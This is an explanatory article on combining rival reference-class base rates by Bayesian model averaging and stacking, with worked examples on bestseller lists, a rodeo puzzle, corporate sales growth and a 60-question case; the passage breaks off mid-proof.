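# Bayesian model averaging and stacking over rival reference classes

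## Why reference classes disagree and what it means to weight them

Bayesian model averaging and stacking both combine the predictions of several models into a single forecast by taking a weighted average, but the two methods use different ways of calculating the weights. Statisticians developed them for ordinary statistical models. They can also help a forecaster who has found several defensible base rates for the same event and doesn't know which to believe.

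A reference class is a set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar to the one at hand, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the forecast event happened. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky supplied the theory behind forecasting from base rates. They found that people who plan a project from its own details tend to underestimate its cost and duration. Looking up how similar projects turned out partly corrects this error.

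A prediction from similar cases depends on which cases count as similar. Someone who meets a bear could class it as a land mammal, most of which are harmless, or as a large predator, most of which are dangerous. Both classes are sensible, but they give opposite answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, trace it to John Venn in 1866 and define it for an individual who belongs to two classes, neither contained in the other, in which the event being predicted has different rates.

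A puzzle about gatecrashers illustrates the problem. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 of them have paid. Ten of the thousand are Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three are Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian. The class that fits him best, Canadian Scouts, has no other members, so it provides no base rate. Narrowing the class until its members match the case exactly generally fails for this reason. In this puzzle, the counts prove that Alfred paid, although none of the three base rates does. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian.

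Reference classes do not always disagree this much. One example in *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter from Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course, is the probability that Joe Biden, then 288 days into his presidency, would still be in office on November 1, 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, or 84%. Excluding the five presidents who had left office before day 288 raises that to 92%. Actuarial tables for a 78-year-old man give about 85%. These estimates are close enough that a forecaster could use any of them with little harm. The chapter also includes a cautionary example, a 2016 article that put Donald Trump's chance of winning at 3%. The article started from a base rate of zero among candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", a class whose definition already assumes that its members will lose.

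Honest forecasters disagree too, because the classes they choose depend on how they think the world works. *Multitudinous outside views*, a forecaster's blog post written when GPT-3 was new, makes this point about the effects of AI over the following decade. The forecaster guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would look at supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet drawn much investment, and that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would look at a sped-up version of the evolution of intelligence. The post recommends consulting several classes, and Steinhardt's chapter likewise recommends averaging over many. One reader of the post replied that the real issue was then how to weight them.

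### One book, four classes

One November, Steinhardt and the rest of the course staff had to predict whether *Will*, an autobiography, would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books that week. Steinhardt copied six weeks of bestseller lists, which contain five week-to-week transitions. *Will* had been first the week before and seventh the week before that, which suggested four reference classes.

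| Books that were | In the top three a week later | Base rate | Score out of 10 | Guessed bias | Guessed spread | Final share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the top three | 5 of 15 | 0.33 | 6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 51% |
| number one | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 26% |
| in the top three, and in the top eight a week earlier | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 18% |
| number one, and in the top eight a week earlier | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 5% |

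The widest class has the most data but resembles *Will* least, while the closest match has only two books. Steinhardt first gave each class a score out of 10, based on both the amount of data and the closeness of the analogy. With the scores in the table, the weighted average is (6 × 0.33 + 3.5 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.50) / 14.5, or 0.31. Steinhardt got 0.30 by mistakenly using 4 and 3.5 for the two middle classes, which hardly changes the result.

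Either figure looks too low, though. A number-one book should have a better chance of staying in the top three than a top-three book in general, so the widest class should set a floor of about 0.33. The second pass accounts for this by treating each base rate as a noisy estimate of the probability for *Will*, with two sources of error. The first is the difference between the class and the case, for which Steinhardt guessed a bias (how far the long-run rate in the class lies above or below the probability for *Will*) and a spread around that bias. The second is small numbers, which add a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/(N − 1) for a class of N books with base rate p. One then subtracts the bias from each base rate and averages the corrected rates, weighting each by one over its total variance.

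For the widest class, the total variance is 0.1² + 0.016, or 0.026. For the smallest, it is 0.07² + 0.25, or 0.255, about ten times as much. So the widest class gets half the weight and the smallest, which Steinhardt thought was the best match, gets a twentieth, which gives a combined estimate of 0.34.

This method handles sample size more rigorously than scores out of ten, but the rise to 0.34 comes from one guess, the bias of −0.1 for the widest class. With the same variances, a bias of zero gives 0.29 and a bias of −0.2 gives 0.39. The formula also assumes independent errors, but these are dependent because every number-one book is also a top-three book. Steinhardt took some weight off the number-one class for this reason and ended at 0.36. In *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show that one over the variance is the best weight when estimates are unbiased and independent.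 For practical use, they suggest something closer to one over the standard deviation, without much confidence. With dependent errors, the exact solution can include negative weights.

Another staff member reasoned that autobiographies often stay in the top three for a while and that this one had been well received, so they gave a probability well above 50%, and were right. In the discussion under *Multitudinous outside views*, one reply concludes that weights are better than nothing but a causal model is better than weights. It gives the example of Tesla's stock price. Once a forecaster models prices as a random walk, only volatility is left to estimate, and the choice of reference class matters much less. This is good advice where such a model exists, but nobody has one for many of the events that people use base rates to forecast.

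The weights came from judgements about how close each class's analogy was and how large its bias might be, not from how well the four base rates had predicted anything. A second forecaster with different intuitions about bestsellers would have chosen other weights, and neither could have shown the other to be wrong.

### Weighting classes by their past predictions

The alternative is to weight each class by how well it predicted cases that have already resolved. For *Will*, we would go back through a few years of bestseller lists, work out what each of the four classes would have implied for each number-one book at the time, and give more weight to the classes that forecast better. This turns the choice between reference classes into a choice between statistical models. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan recommend much the same for human forecasters in *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, where the weights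 can reflect each forecaster's past performance.

Roth and Tolbert argue that data on many cases can help resolve disagreements between reference classes that arguments about similarity leave unresolved, even though no data can decide between two classes for a single case. If two models often disagree by more than some margin, we can look at only the cases where the first model's probability is higher by more than that margin. The models' average forecasts for those cases cannot both be close to the fraction in which the event happened, so at least one model is measurably off. Correcting that model on those cases lowers its squared error. The check can then be repeated, including on cases where the second model's probability is higher, until the two models nearly agree.

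By Roth and Tolbert's rough calculation, it takes about 34,000 cases to bring two fairly good models within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases, so someone with forty past technology projects can't repair the classes this way. Weighting the classes is a more modest aim, because it requires estimating only one number per class.

To say which class did better, one needs a score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. If the forecast for a yes-or-no event is q, the score is ln q when the event happens and ln(1 − q) when it doesn't. Scores are zero at best and otherwise negative, and higher is better. (Some authors flip the sign and speak of log loss, as in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), and then lower is better.)

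A forecaster cannot expect to gain under this score by exaggerating. If the true chance is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 earns −0.67 on average and a forecast of 0.9 earns −0.98. Statisticians call a score proper when forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), in 1950 Brier became the first to look for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, and he proposed one that uses squared error.

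*Scoring Rules*, another chapter of Steinhardt's course, points out that the log score is more sensitive than Brier's score at small probabilities. Suppose one class gave an event a probability of 1%, another gave it 0.1%, and the event happens. The squared errors are almost equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but the log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. For rare events, that difference can decide the weights. If the event has never happened in a class and that frequency of zero is used as the probability, the class gets a log score of minus infinity the first time the event happens.

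The other ingredient is the mixture, the weighted arithmetic average of several probability forecasts, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. Say class A gives an event a probability of 0.2, class B gives it 0.6, and the event happens:

- Separately, A scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 and B scores ln 0.6 = −0.51, an average of −1.06.
- The equal mixture gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 and scores ln 0.4 = −0.92.

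The mixture's score is higher than the average of the two scores. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan explain that a mixture never scores below the weighted average of its members' scores, because the logarithm is a concave function. A mixture can also score higher than every member. If the same two forecasts are made in a second case and the event does not happen, A totals −1.83 over both cases and B totals −1.43. A mixture with a quarter of the weight on A and the rest on B forecasts 0.5 in both cases and totals −1.39.

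Mixtures work the same way when the forecast is a whole distribution, such as one over how many years a project will take. The mixture averages the distributions, not the durations themselves. If one class's distribution is concentrated around two years and another's around ten, an equal mixture has a peak near each and may put very little probability on six years, the average of the two.

### Whether any of the classes is the true one

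The meaning of a weight depends on how the list of models relates to the truth. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) distinguish three situations, whose definitions go back to a 1994 book by Bernardo and Smith. The M in each situation's name stands for the list of models.

A list of models is M-closed when one of them is the process that generates the data, though nobody knows which. For example, if a coin comes from a box that holds two kinds, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 60%, a list with one model for each kind is M-closed.

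A list of models is M-complete when the forecaster could specify the true model, which is not on the list, but uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. For example, an insurer might trust a detailed model of mortality but still quote prices from simple tables.

A list is M-open when the forecaster knows that the true model is missing and cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

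Lists of reference classes are nearly always M-open, because a reference class doesn't describe the process that produces an outcome. A large technology project might fail because a supplier goes bankrupt or the design was wrong, and its class only reflects how somebody sorted the records. Whether the bear attacks depends on whether it is hungry, whether it has cubs nearby and what the walker does next, and neither "land mammal" nor "large predator" describes that process. *Will* belonged to all four of Steinhardt's classes at once, so asking which one it really came from would be odd. The M-complete case is hardly more realistic, since a forecaster who could write down the true model of the bear would have little use for base rates.

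A reference class's frequency is the right probability for a case drawn at random from that class, if nothing else is known about the case. For example, if an insurer pulls one file at random and reveals nothing else about it, the death rate among its policyholders is the right probability of death for that policyholder. In most forecasting questions, though, someone asks about a particular bear or book because of what is already known about it.

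In Bayesian model averaging, a model's weight is the probability that the model is the true one, which makes sense if the list is M-closed, meaning that it includes the true model. This interpretation rarely works for reference classes. A weight of 0.7 on large technology projects can mean that a mixture with 70% of its weight on that class forecast the resolved cases well, but it can't sensibly mean that the next outcome has a 70% chance of coming from that class.

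## Turning reference classes into models and choosing the cases to score them on

To weight a reference class by its past predictions, we first have to turn it into a model that produces predictions. Its base rate is nearly a prediction already, but we still have to handle small counts, especially counts of zero, and decide what the class implies for cases that don't belong to it.

### From a count to a forecast

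Suppose the event happened in s of a class's n members. Nobody knows the long-run rate behind that count, and statisticians usually describe their uncertainty about it with a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. The curve has two positive parameters, a and b, and its height at a rate r is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^(b−1). Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by r for every event and by 1 − r for every non-event. A forecaster who starts with Beta(a, b) therefore ends up with Beta(a + s, b + n − s). The mean of this new curve is the probability that the event will happen in the next member:

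(s + a) / (n + a + b)

The starting curve, or prior, in effect adds *a* events and *b* non-events to the real count. A common choice, the Jeffreys prior, is Beta(½, ½), which adds half an event and half a non-event. With this prior, the estimate from the widest class for *Will* rises only from 5 in 15 (0.33) to 5.5 in 16 (0.34). The estimate from the class of number-one books rises more, from 0.20 to 0.25, because that class has only five members.

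This correction, which statisticians call smoothing, matters most when the event has never happened in the class. A class with 0 events in 20 members would forecast zero. If the event then happened in a scored case, the class would score minus infinity and lose all its weight under any method that scores the classes separately, however well it had done on a thousand other cases. Twenty members are too few to justify a forecast of zero, since an event with a true rate of 5% will be absent from a class of that size 36% of the time. With Beta(½, ½) the forecast is 0.5/21, or about 2.4%, and the worst possible score is −3.7.

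The estimate depends on the prior. The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), turns 0 of 20 into 4.5%. Someone who expects rates of around 1% in this field might choose Beta(0.1, 9.9), which has a mean of 1%, and get 0.3%. The prior is therefore part of the class model, and a forecaster who can't choose between two priors can list the same class twice, once with each prior. The scoring cases then provide some evidence about which is better. For instance, a forecast of 4.5% earns a better log score than one of 2.4% if the event happens in more than about one scoring case in 30.

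A single forecast depends only on the mean of the beta distribution, but the width also matters when a model forecasts several cases in a row and learns from each. The class for *Will* with one success in two books gives the next book a 0.5 probability of success. If that book succeeds, the count becomes two in three, and the probability for the following book rises to 2.5/4, or 0.625. The examples below use fixed forecasts to keep the arithmetic simple, which is a fair approximation for classes with many members.

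### Scoring every class on the same cases

The class of Boy Scouts at the rodeo gives Alfred a 90% chance of having paid, but it gives no forecast for anyone who isn't a Scout. We can fix this by splitting the attendees into members and non-members of a class and using a separate rate for each group. Nine of the 10 Scouts paid, which leaves one payer among the other 990 attendees, a rate of 0.1%. Two of the three Canadians paid, which leaves 8 among the other 997, or 0.8%. Each of the three classes now gives a forecast for all thousand people, so we can score them. None of the counts is zero, so we can use the raw rates.

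| Class | Forecast for members | Forecast for everyone else | Average log score on its own members | Total log score on all 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 1% | none left | −0.06 | −56.0 |
| Scouts | 90% | 0.1% | −0.33 | −11.1 |
| Canadians | 67% | 0.8% | −0.64 | −48.5 |

The two columns of scores rank the classes differently. If we score each class on its own members, the class of all attendees looks best, because almost nobody in it paid and a forecast of 1% is nearly always close. That score mostly measures how predictable the members are, and is little guide to whether the class helps to predict anything. If we instead score the classes on the thousand people for whom all three provide a forecast, knowing who is a Scout is far more useful than knowing who is Canadian, which is only a little better than knowing nothing.

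We can't compare reference classes by how well each fits its own members. A class of large dams and a class of smartphone launches might each describe its own past well, and comparing the two fits would only show whether dams or launches are more predictable. To compare the classes as guides to a new project, we need a set of projects for which both give a forecast.

The rodeo scores have their own flaw: the rates were estimated from the same thousand people used to score them, which makes finer splits look better than they are. The effect hardly matters here, since one extra rate can't explain a gap of 45 points across a thousand people, but it would matter a lot with 40 cases and a dozen splits.

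### Broad classes, narrow classes and overfitting

Choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model, as the law professor Edward Cheng argued in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009). In his motivating example, a woman develops cancer after a spill of a known carcinogen and sues. She tries to show that the exposure doubled her risk, which most courts accept as enough to reach a jury. To do that, she needs to know her risk before the spill. Her lawyers will propose the class of women under fifty with no family history of cancer, who have a low background risk. The defendant will point out that she smokes, or takes hormone supplements, and propose a class with a higher one. If the jury defines the class by everything known about her, it contains only her.

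Jurors can dismiss a silly reference class, such as women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive a red sedan. Lawyers know this, so they propose plausible classes that conflict, and jurors' intuition doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Cheng compares this to fitting a curve to data on students' study hours and grades. A straight line may miss a real bend in the relationship. A fourth-degree polynomial can follow the points more closely, but it also fits noise, so it predicts the next group of students worse than a simpler curve would. A class that is too narrow is like the polynomial because its rate reflects chance variation among its few members. A class that is too broad is like the straight line, since it ignores differences that the data could have revealed.

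Statisticians have criteria for striking this balance. In the full essay, Cheng (2009) relies mainly on Akaike's information criterion (AIC). For our purposes, AIC is a model's total log score on the data it was fitted to, minus one point for each number estimated in the fitting. The subtraction estimates how much the score on the old data overstates the score the model would get on the same amount of new data.

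Say that 12 of 40 technology projects failed, and somebody proposes to split them into 20 public projects and 20 private ones:

- If 7 of the public projects and 5 of the private ones failed, the split raises the total log score from −24.4 to −24.2. It also needs two rates instead of one, which costs a point, so the broad class is better.
- If 10 public and 2 private projects failed, the split raises the score to −20.4. That is a gain of four points for a cost of one, so the narrow classes are better.

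Cheng calls the two problems "precisely one and the same". That seems right when the classes are different ways of splitting one table of cases, because dividing the cases into groups and giving each group its own rate is a very simple regression. It is less clearly right when the classes come from different tables, because AIC can compare two models of the same 40 projects but not a model of those projects with a model of 58 presidential terms.

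Cheng also acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the best reference class, because nobody knows how to find the best model of a phenomenon. A court doesn't need the best class, because it only has to decide which side's class is better. Forecasters usually have no opponent to propose a rival class, so they compile the whole list of candidates themselves, and the classes they include limit how good the result can be.

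### Too many possible classes

The reader who asked how to weight the classes, in the discussion under the blog post on outside views, also pointed out how many possible classes there are. For the post's question about Tesla's stock price in six months, N stocks give 2^N possible sets, and far more if each set can also cover any combination of past periods. The problem is worse for the post's question about how long Kim Jong Un will live. A forecaster could use North Korean men, the other men in Kim's family, dictators, dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Qaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme. Any further fact about the world might define another class. The reader concluded that we should distrust any prior spread over "all reference classes", and added that forecasters should be less sure of their weights because the classes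 that come to mind reflect their past experience.

The objection has a statistical side too. Suppose there are ten scoring cases, five of which had the event, and a thousand worthless classes that each label every case "likely" or "unlikely" by coin toss. The chance that at least one class labels all ten correctly is 62%. A forecaster who tries enough classes will find one with a perfect record, even if none of them has any predictive value. AIC's penalty doesn't correct for this, because it depends on the number of rates a model estimates, not on how many models were tried. The practical defence is to write down a short list of classes before seeing their scores.

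Roth and Tolbert offer a partial answer to the worry that a short list is arbitrary. Their method takes the cases on which two models disagree as the next class to check, so nobody has to list the possible classes in advance. The number of cases needed for this check doesn't grow with the number of facts recorded about each case. So even if there are endlessly many possible classes, we aren't left with two equally well-supported models that often disagree.

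This test works for insurers and hospitals, which make the same kind of forecast thousands of times. It doesn't help with Kim's lifespan, where there are few comparable cases and the two models may differ on only three of them. Even with plenty of data, the test can only refute models that somebody has proposed. If two classes leave out the same relevant factor, their forecasts won't differ because of it, so comparing them won't reveal the omission.

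### A test on corporate sales growth

Few published tests compare reference classes on a large scale. One of the most thorough is Theising's (2024) *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, which uses about 304,000 yearly observations of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm in each year, Theising gathered a class of at least 20 similar firms from earlier years whose later growth was already known when the forecast was made. The forecast was the distribution of growth rates in that class.

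The classes differed in how they defined "similar". The simplest class included every firm from the preceding years. Others included only firms in the same industry, or firms with similar sales. For the rest, Theising ranked all the firms on one or more measures, such as past sales growth or profit margin, and took the closest ones. In one version, Theising first used principal component analysis to condense the measures into a few combined ones.

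To judge the forecasts, Theising recorded the percentile of each forecast distribution at which the firm's actual growth fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that outcomes happen as often as predicted, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with half below 0.5, for example, and 5% below 0.05. The error measure adds up the departures from this pattern at nine points, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The table gives the best result for each kind of class.

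| How the class was formed | Error, one year ahead | Error, three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Closest firms on several measures, after condensing them | 0.0045 | 0.0146 |
| Closest firms on several measures | 0.0065 | 0.0223 |
| Closest firms on one measure | 0.0157 | 0.0290 |
| All firms | 0.0454 | 0.0924 |
| Firms with similar sales | 0.0516 | 0.1028 |
| Firms in the same industry | 0.0653 | 0.1423 |

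An analyst would probably choose firms in the same industry first, but that class gave the worst-calibrated forecasts, worse even than using every firm in the market. The errors are all fairly small, though. An error of 0.0653 over nine points is an average miss of 0.7 percentage points, and 0.0045 is an average miss of 0.05 percentage points.

Surprisingly, the classes that predicted best one year ahead included firms that resembled the target on at least one measure, without requiring a resemblance on all of them. Theising takes this as support for the outside view, in which many loosely similar cases predict better than a close study of what makes one case special.

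The table measures calibration, which is only part of what we want from a forecast, so it doesn't show how the classes would rank by log score. If the market as a whole behaves steadily, a class of all firms can be perfectly calibrated while giving the same forecast for a collapsing retailer and a booming software company. The log score would reward a class whose forecasts distinguished the two firms, but the calibration measure doesn't. Theising acknowledges this and explains that the aim was to find calibrated forecasts, if any exist, for a quantity that is very hard to predict.

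There was also a practical obstacle to using the log score. Scoring rules compare methods fairly only on identical cases, and the classes needed different data. A class based on ten years of past growth can't give a forecast for a firm with a shorter history, and more than half of the observations lacked that figure. Restricting the test to firms with complete records would have left mostly long-surviving firms. Theising instead scored each class on whatever cases it could forecast, which meant comparing classes on somewhat different firms. Anyone who scores reference classes on real records will face this choice. For setting weights, identical cases seem to me the only workable option, since a mixture needs a forecast from every class in it.

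Where a class lacks the data for a case, it can fall back on a broader class's rate.

The test has two further limits. Theising tried 67,420 combinations of measures and settings for each forecast horizon and picked the winners on the same backtest, so the lowest errors are probably slightly too low. Most of the figures are based on at least 100,000 forecasts, so luck can't account for the gap between 0.0045 and 0.0653, but it could easily account for the gap between the winner's 0.0045 and the runner-up's 0.0046. Also, a forecast can be scored only if the firm survives. After one year 97% of firms were still in the data, but after ten years only 48% were, so the ten-year results describe only the firms that lasted.

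### Where scoring cases come from

Theising's cases came from one big table that could be split in many ways. This is the easiest situation, because cases are plentiful and every row belongs to some class under every split. The main danger is using a case's own outcome to forecast it. For example, the class for *Will* has one success in two books, so it forecasts 0.5 for both, and each book scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. If we remove the successful book before forecasting it, the class has 0 successes in 1 book, and smoothing gives a forecast of 0.25. If we remove the unsuccessful book instead, the class has 1 success in 1 book, and the forecast is 0.75. Each book then scores ln 0.25, or −1.39. Forecasting each case from all the others, or only from earlier ones as Theising did, prevents a case from improving its own score.

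The classes often come from different datasets. Someone asking whether a government will finish a new computer system on time might consult one dataset of public construction projects, another of software projects, and a list of that government's promises. The scoring cases can then be a set of resolved questions, perhaps from a forecasting tournament, with a forecast from each class for every question. These questions can be much closer to the target than the cases in any one dataset, but there are fewer of them. They also require more judgement, because somebody has to decide what "public construction projects" implies for a question about a tax database. Ideally, that person should not know how the question turned out. Questions can also overlap, and five that all depend on the same election provide little more evidence than one.

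When there are no similar cases, the target's own history may provide some. Every year in which the event could have happened but didn't is a case on which each class's forecast can be scored. Suppose one class implies a 5% chance per year and another 1%. After 30 years without the event, their log scores are −1.54 and −0.30, so the record was about 3.4 times as probable under the second class as under the first. Forecasters of advanced AI use the fact that it hasn't arrived yet in this way.

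Such cases are certainly relevant, but the event occurred in none of them, so the lowest forecast always scores best. A forecast of zero every year would score perfectly until the event first occurred. These cases also barely distinguish between low rates. Thirty years without the event favour an annual rate of 0.01% over one of 0.1% by a factor of only 1.03, even though the two rates imply very different risks over the next century.

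### Whether the weights carry over

Weighting by past predictions assumes that the classes that predicted the scoring cases well will also predict the target well. Within each class, Theising similarly has to assume that the link between a firm's characteristics and its later growth stays about the same over time. The backtest could partly check this assumption by trying windows of 5 to 30 years of past data, but a forecaster with one unusual target can't check it on that target.

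The rodeo shows how the assumption can fail. The Scout class scored well mostly on ordinary attendees, by picking out nearly all of the few who paid. Only one person there, Alfred, was both a Scout and a Canadian, so the thousand cases give almost no direct evidence about which of the two classes to trust for a person like that. Scoring more ordinary attendees would make the weights more precise but no more relevant to someone like Alfred.

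Choosing the cases involves a trade-off much like the one in choosing the class. A forecaster can use only the cases that closely resemble the target and get noisy weights, or use a wide range of cases and hope that the ranking of the classes holds across them. This is the reference class problem again, now applied to the scoring cases. It is milder here because two forecasters who disagree about the base rate may still agree on which questions to test it on, but the scores can't settle which questions to use.

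### When the cases don't determine the weights

Even a large set of relevant cases can fail to determine the weights. Suppose three classes give the same forecasts every time, 5%, 20% and 50%, and the event happened in 20% of the scoring cases. We get a forecast of 20% by putting all the weight on the middle class, but also by putting two-thirds on the first class and one-third on the third, because ⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 50% = 20%. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (⅔, 0, ⅓) therefore get the same score, as does any blend of the two. The middle class clearly scores best when we score each class separately, but we can't distinguish the two sets of weights by scoring the mixture, however many cases of this kind we have.

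This is harmless as long as the classes' estimates stay at 5%, 20% and 50%. But if their estimates for the target are 1%, 20% and 90%, the first set of weights gives 20% and the second gives about 31%.

The remedy is to find cases on which the classes' forecasts differ in different ways. For two classes, one kind of case on which they disagree is enough, because there is only one weight to find. Three classes generally need at least two kinds, and so on. Where such cases don't exist, the data can't determine the weights, and the analyst has to add another criterion, such as a preference for nearly equal weights.

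### An example with 60 questions

This invented example is small enough to work through by hand with each method of setting weights. A forecaster has 60 resolved questions, in two groups of 30, and two reference classes, each of which gives one fixed forecast per group.

| Group | Questions | Class A's forecast | Class B's forecast | Times the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 30% | 6 (20%) |
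| 2 | 30 | 50% | 20% | 12 (40%) |

Neither class is right about either group. In the first group, the event happened 20% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts, and B gets a slightly better log score. In the second group, A is too high by 10 points and B is too low by 20, so A scores clearly better. An equal mixture would forecast 20% and 35%, which is closer to what happened in each group than either class's forecast. No mixture matches both groups exactly, because matching the first requires half the weight on A and matching the second requires two-thirds.

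Roth and Tolbert's test applies here because the classes disagree by at least 20 percentage points on every question, but with only 30 questions in each group it can't refute much. If B's 20% were the true rate in the second group, 12 or more events would occur about 1% of the time, so B is probably wrong there. If A's 10% were the true rate in the first group, 6 or more events would occur about 7% of the time, which is at most weak evidence against A. The outcomes are well within the range expected by chance under the other two forecasts.

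One class's forecast is higher than the other's in one group and lower in the other group, so some weights fit the data better than others. With equal starting weights, Bayesian model averaging gives A 88% of the weight, while stacking gives it about 60%.

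## How Bayesian model averaging sets the weights

In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), a forecaster gives each listed model a starting probability of being the true one, then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and uses the results as weights.

Statisticians developed the method as an alternative to picking the best-looking model and ignoring the rest. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues warn in the standard tutorial, *Bayesian model averaging*, that this habit makes people overconfident because it leaves out uncertainty about which model to use. The choice of model can change the estimate a great deal. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, cites work by Durlauf and co-authors on whether capital punishment deters murder. Their 20 models gave estimates ranging from 21 lives saved per execution to 64 lives lost.

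### The formula

Number the models from 1 to K, and let y stand for the outcomes of all the scoring cases. The weight on model k, in the form that Yao and colleagues give, is

P(k | y) = P(k) × p(y | k) / Σⱼ P(j) × p(y | j)

- P(k) is the prior weight, the probability that the forecaster gives model k before seeing any scoring case.
- p(y | k) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that model k gave to the whole set of outcomes.
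- The sum in the denominator runs over all K models and makes the weights add up to one.

The forecast for a new case is then a mixture with these weights. If z is the outcome of the new case,

p(z | y) = Σₖ P(k | y) × p(z | y, k)

where p(z | y, k) is model k's own forecast for z after it has learned from y.

When a model has an unknown parameter, the probability of the data depends on that parameter's value. The marginal likelihood is the average of this probability over the prior. Suppose a class model has an unknown long-run rate r with a flat prior, and the event happened in the first of three cases but not in the other two. For any particular r, the probability of that sequence is r(1 − r)². The marginal likelihood is the integral of this from r = 0 to r = 1, which is 1/12.

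### A weight is a track record

We can get the same number without an integral by forecasting the cases one at a time and updating the model after each. With a flat prior, the probability of an event after s events in n cases is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The first case is an event, which has probability 1/2. The probability of another event is then 2/3, so the non-event that follows has probability 1/3. After one event in two cases, the probability of an event is 1/2 again, so the last non-event also has probability 1/2. The product is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

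This works for any model, because the probability of a sequence is always the probability of the first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

p(y | k) = p(y₁ | k) × p(y₂ | y₁, k) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, k)

According to *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019), statisticians have used this factorisation at least since Dawid's 1984 work on sequential prediction. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, point out that the product does not depend on the order of the cases. If the event had come last in the example, the probabilities would have been 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which also multiply to 1/12.

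Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log scores, so the formula for the weights becomes

weight on class k ∝ prior weight × exp(total log score of its one-step-ahead forecasts)

A class's BMA weight is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to past outcomes. One can also update the weights case by case, as Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) do in *Bayesian Ensembling*, by multiplying each class's weight by the probability it gave to what happened and then rescaling the weights to sum to one. Because the weight depends exponentially on the total log score, even a small average advantage eventually gives one class nearly all the weight. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, finds this tendency in every method of this form.

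### The weights in the 60-question example

Classes A and B make fixed forecasts, so neither has a parameter to average over. We start each at 50%. If the event happens on a question from the first group, where A forecast 10% and B forecast 30%, the weights move to 25% and 75%. If it doesn't happen, they move to 56% and 44%. Six events and 24 non-events give these log scores for the first group:

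- A: 6 ln 0.1 + 24 ln 0.9 = −16.34
- B: 6 ln 0.3 + 24 ln 0.7 = −15.78

In the second group, where A forecast 50% and B forecast 20%, there were 12 events and 18 non-events:

- A: 12 ln 0.5 + 18 ln 0.5 = −20.79
- B: 12 ln 0.2 + 18 ln 0.8 = −23.33

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 50% | 50% |
| Weight after the first group | 36% | 64% |
| Total log score on all 60 questions | −37.14 | −39.11 |
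| Final weight | 88% | 12% |

A's lead of 1.98 points gives it odds of e^1.98, or about 7.2 to 1, and a weight of 7.2/8.2 = 0.88. For a new question like those in the first group, BMA gives 0.88 × 10% + 0.12 × 30%, or about 12%. For one like those in the second group, it gives 0.88 × 50% + 0.12 × 20%, or about 46%. The observed rates were 20% in the first group and 40% in the second.

A's weight of 88% depends on very few outcomes. A 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event occurs, but B gains 1.39 points for each event in the second group that becomes a non-event. If that group had contained 10 events instead of 12, A's weight would have been 31%, lower than B's.

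### What BMA guarantees

If the true model is on the list and the priors are right, no other method does better on average than BMA. In the earlier example, a box holds two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 60%. If there are equally many of each and a coin drawn at random lands heads on its first toss, BMA raises the weight on the second kind from 50% to 75% and the forecast of heads on the next toss from 40% to 50%. This is the right forecast for anyone who knows only what is in the box and how the first toss landed, because half of the coins that land heads on the first toss also land heads on the second.

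This guarantee holds on average over the whole box. On a coin of the second kind, a forecaster who always gives 60% will beat BMA. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, stresses that the guarantee needs correct priors as well as a complete list, since the prior has to match how often each model and parameter value occurs. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) cite a result by Madigan and Raftery as showing that BMA predicts better by log score than a single model does. That result depends on the same condition, since Steel explains that it assumes the data come from BMA's own averaged distribution. Reference classes almost never meet that condition.

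The other guarantee does not require any of the classes to be the true model. Suppose K classes start with equal weights, and BMA forecasts each case before it resolves, then updates the weights. Its total log score is at most ln K below that of the best single class, whatever the outcomes are.

To prove this, we need the probability that BMA's successive forecasts give to the whole record. It is simply the average of the probabilities that the K classes gave to that record, because the rescaling at each update cancels when we multiply the forecasts together. (Zhdanov and Vovk (2009), in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts*, prove this step by induction.) The bound follows in two lines:

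1. BMA's probability for the record = (sum of the K classes' probabilities) / K ≥ (best class's probability) / K, because no probability is negative.
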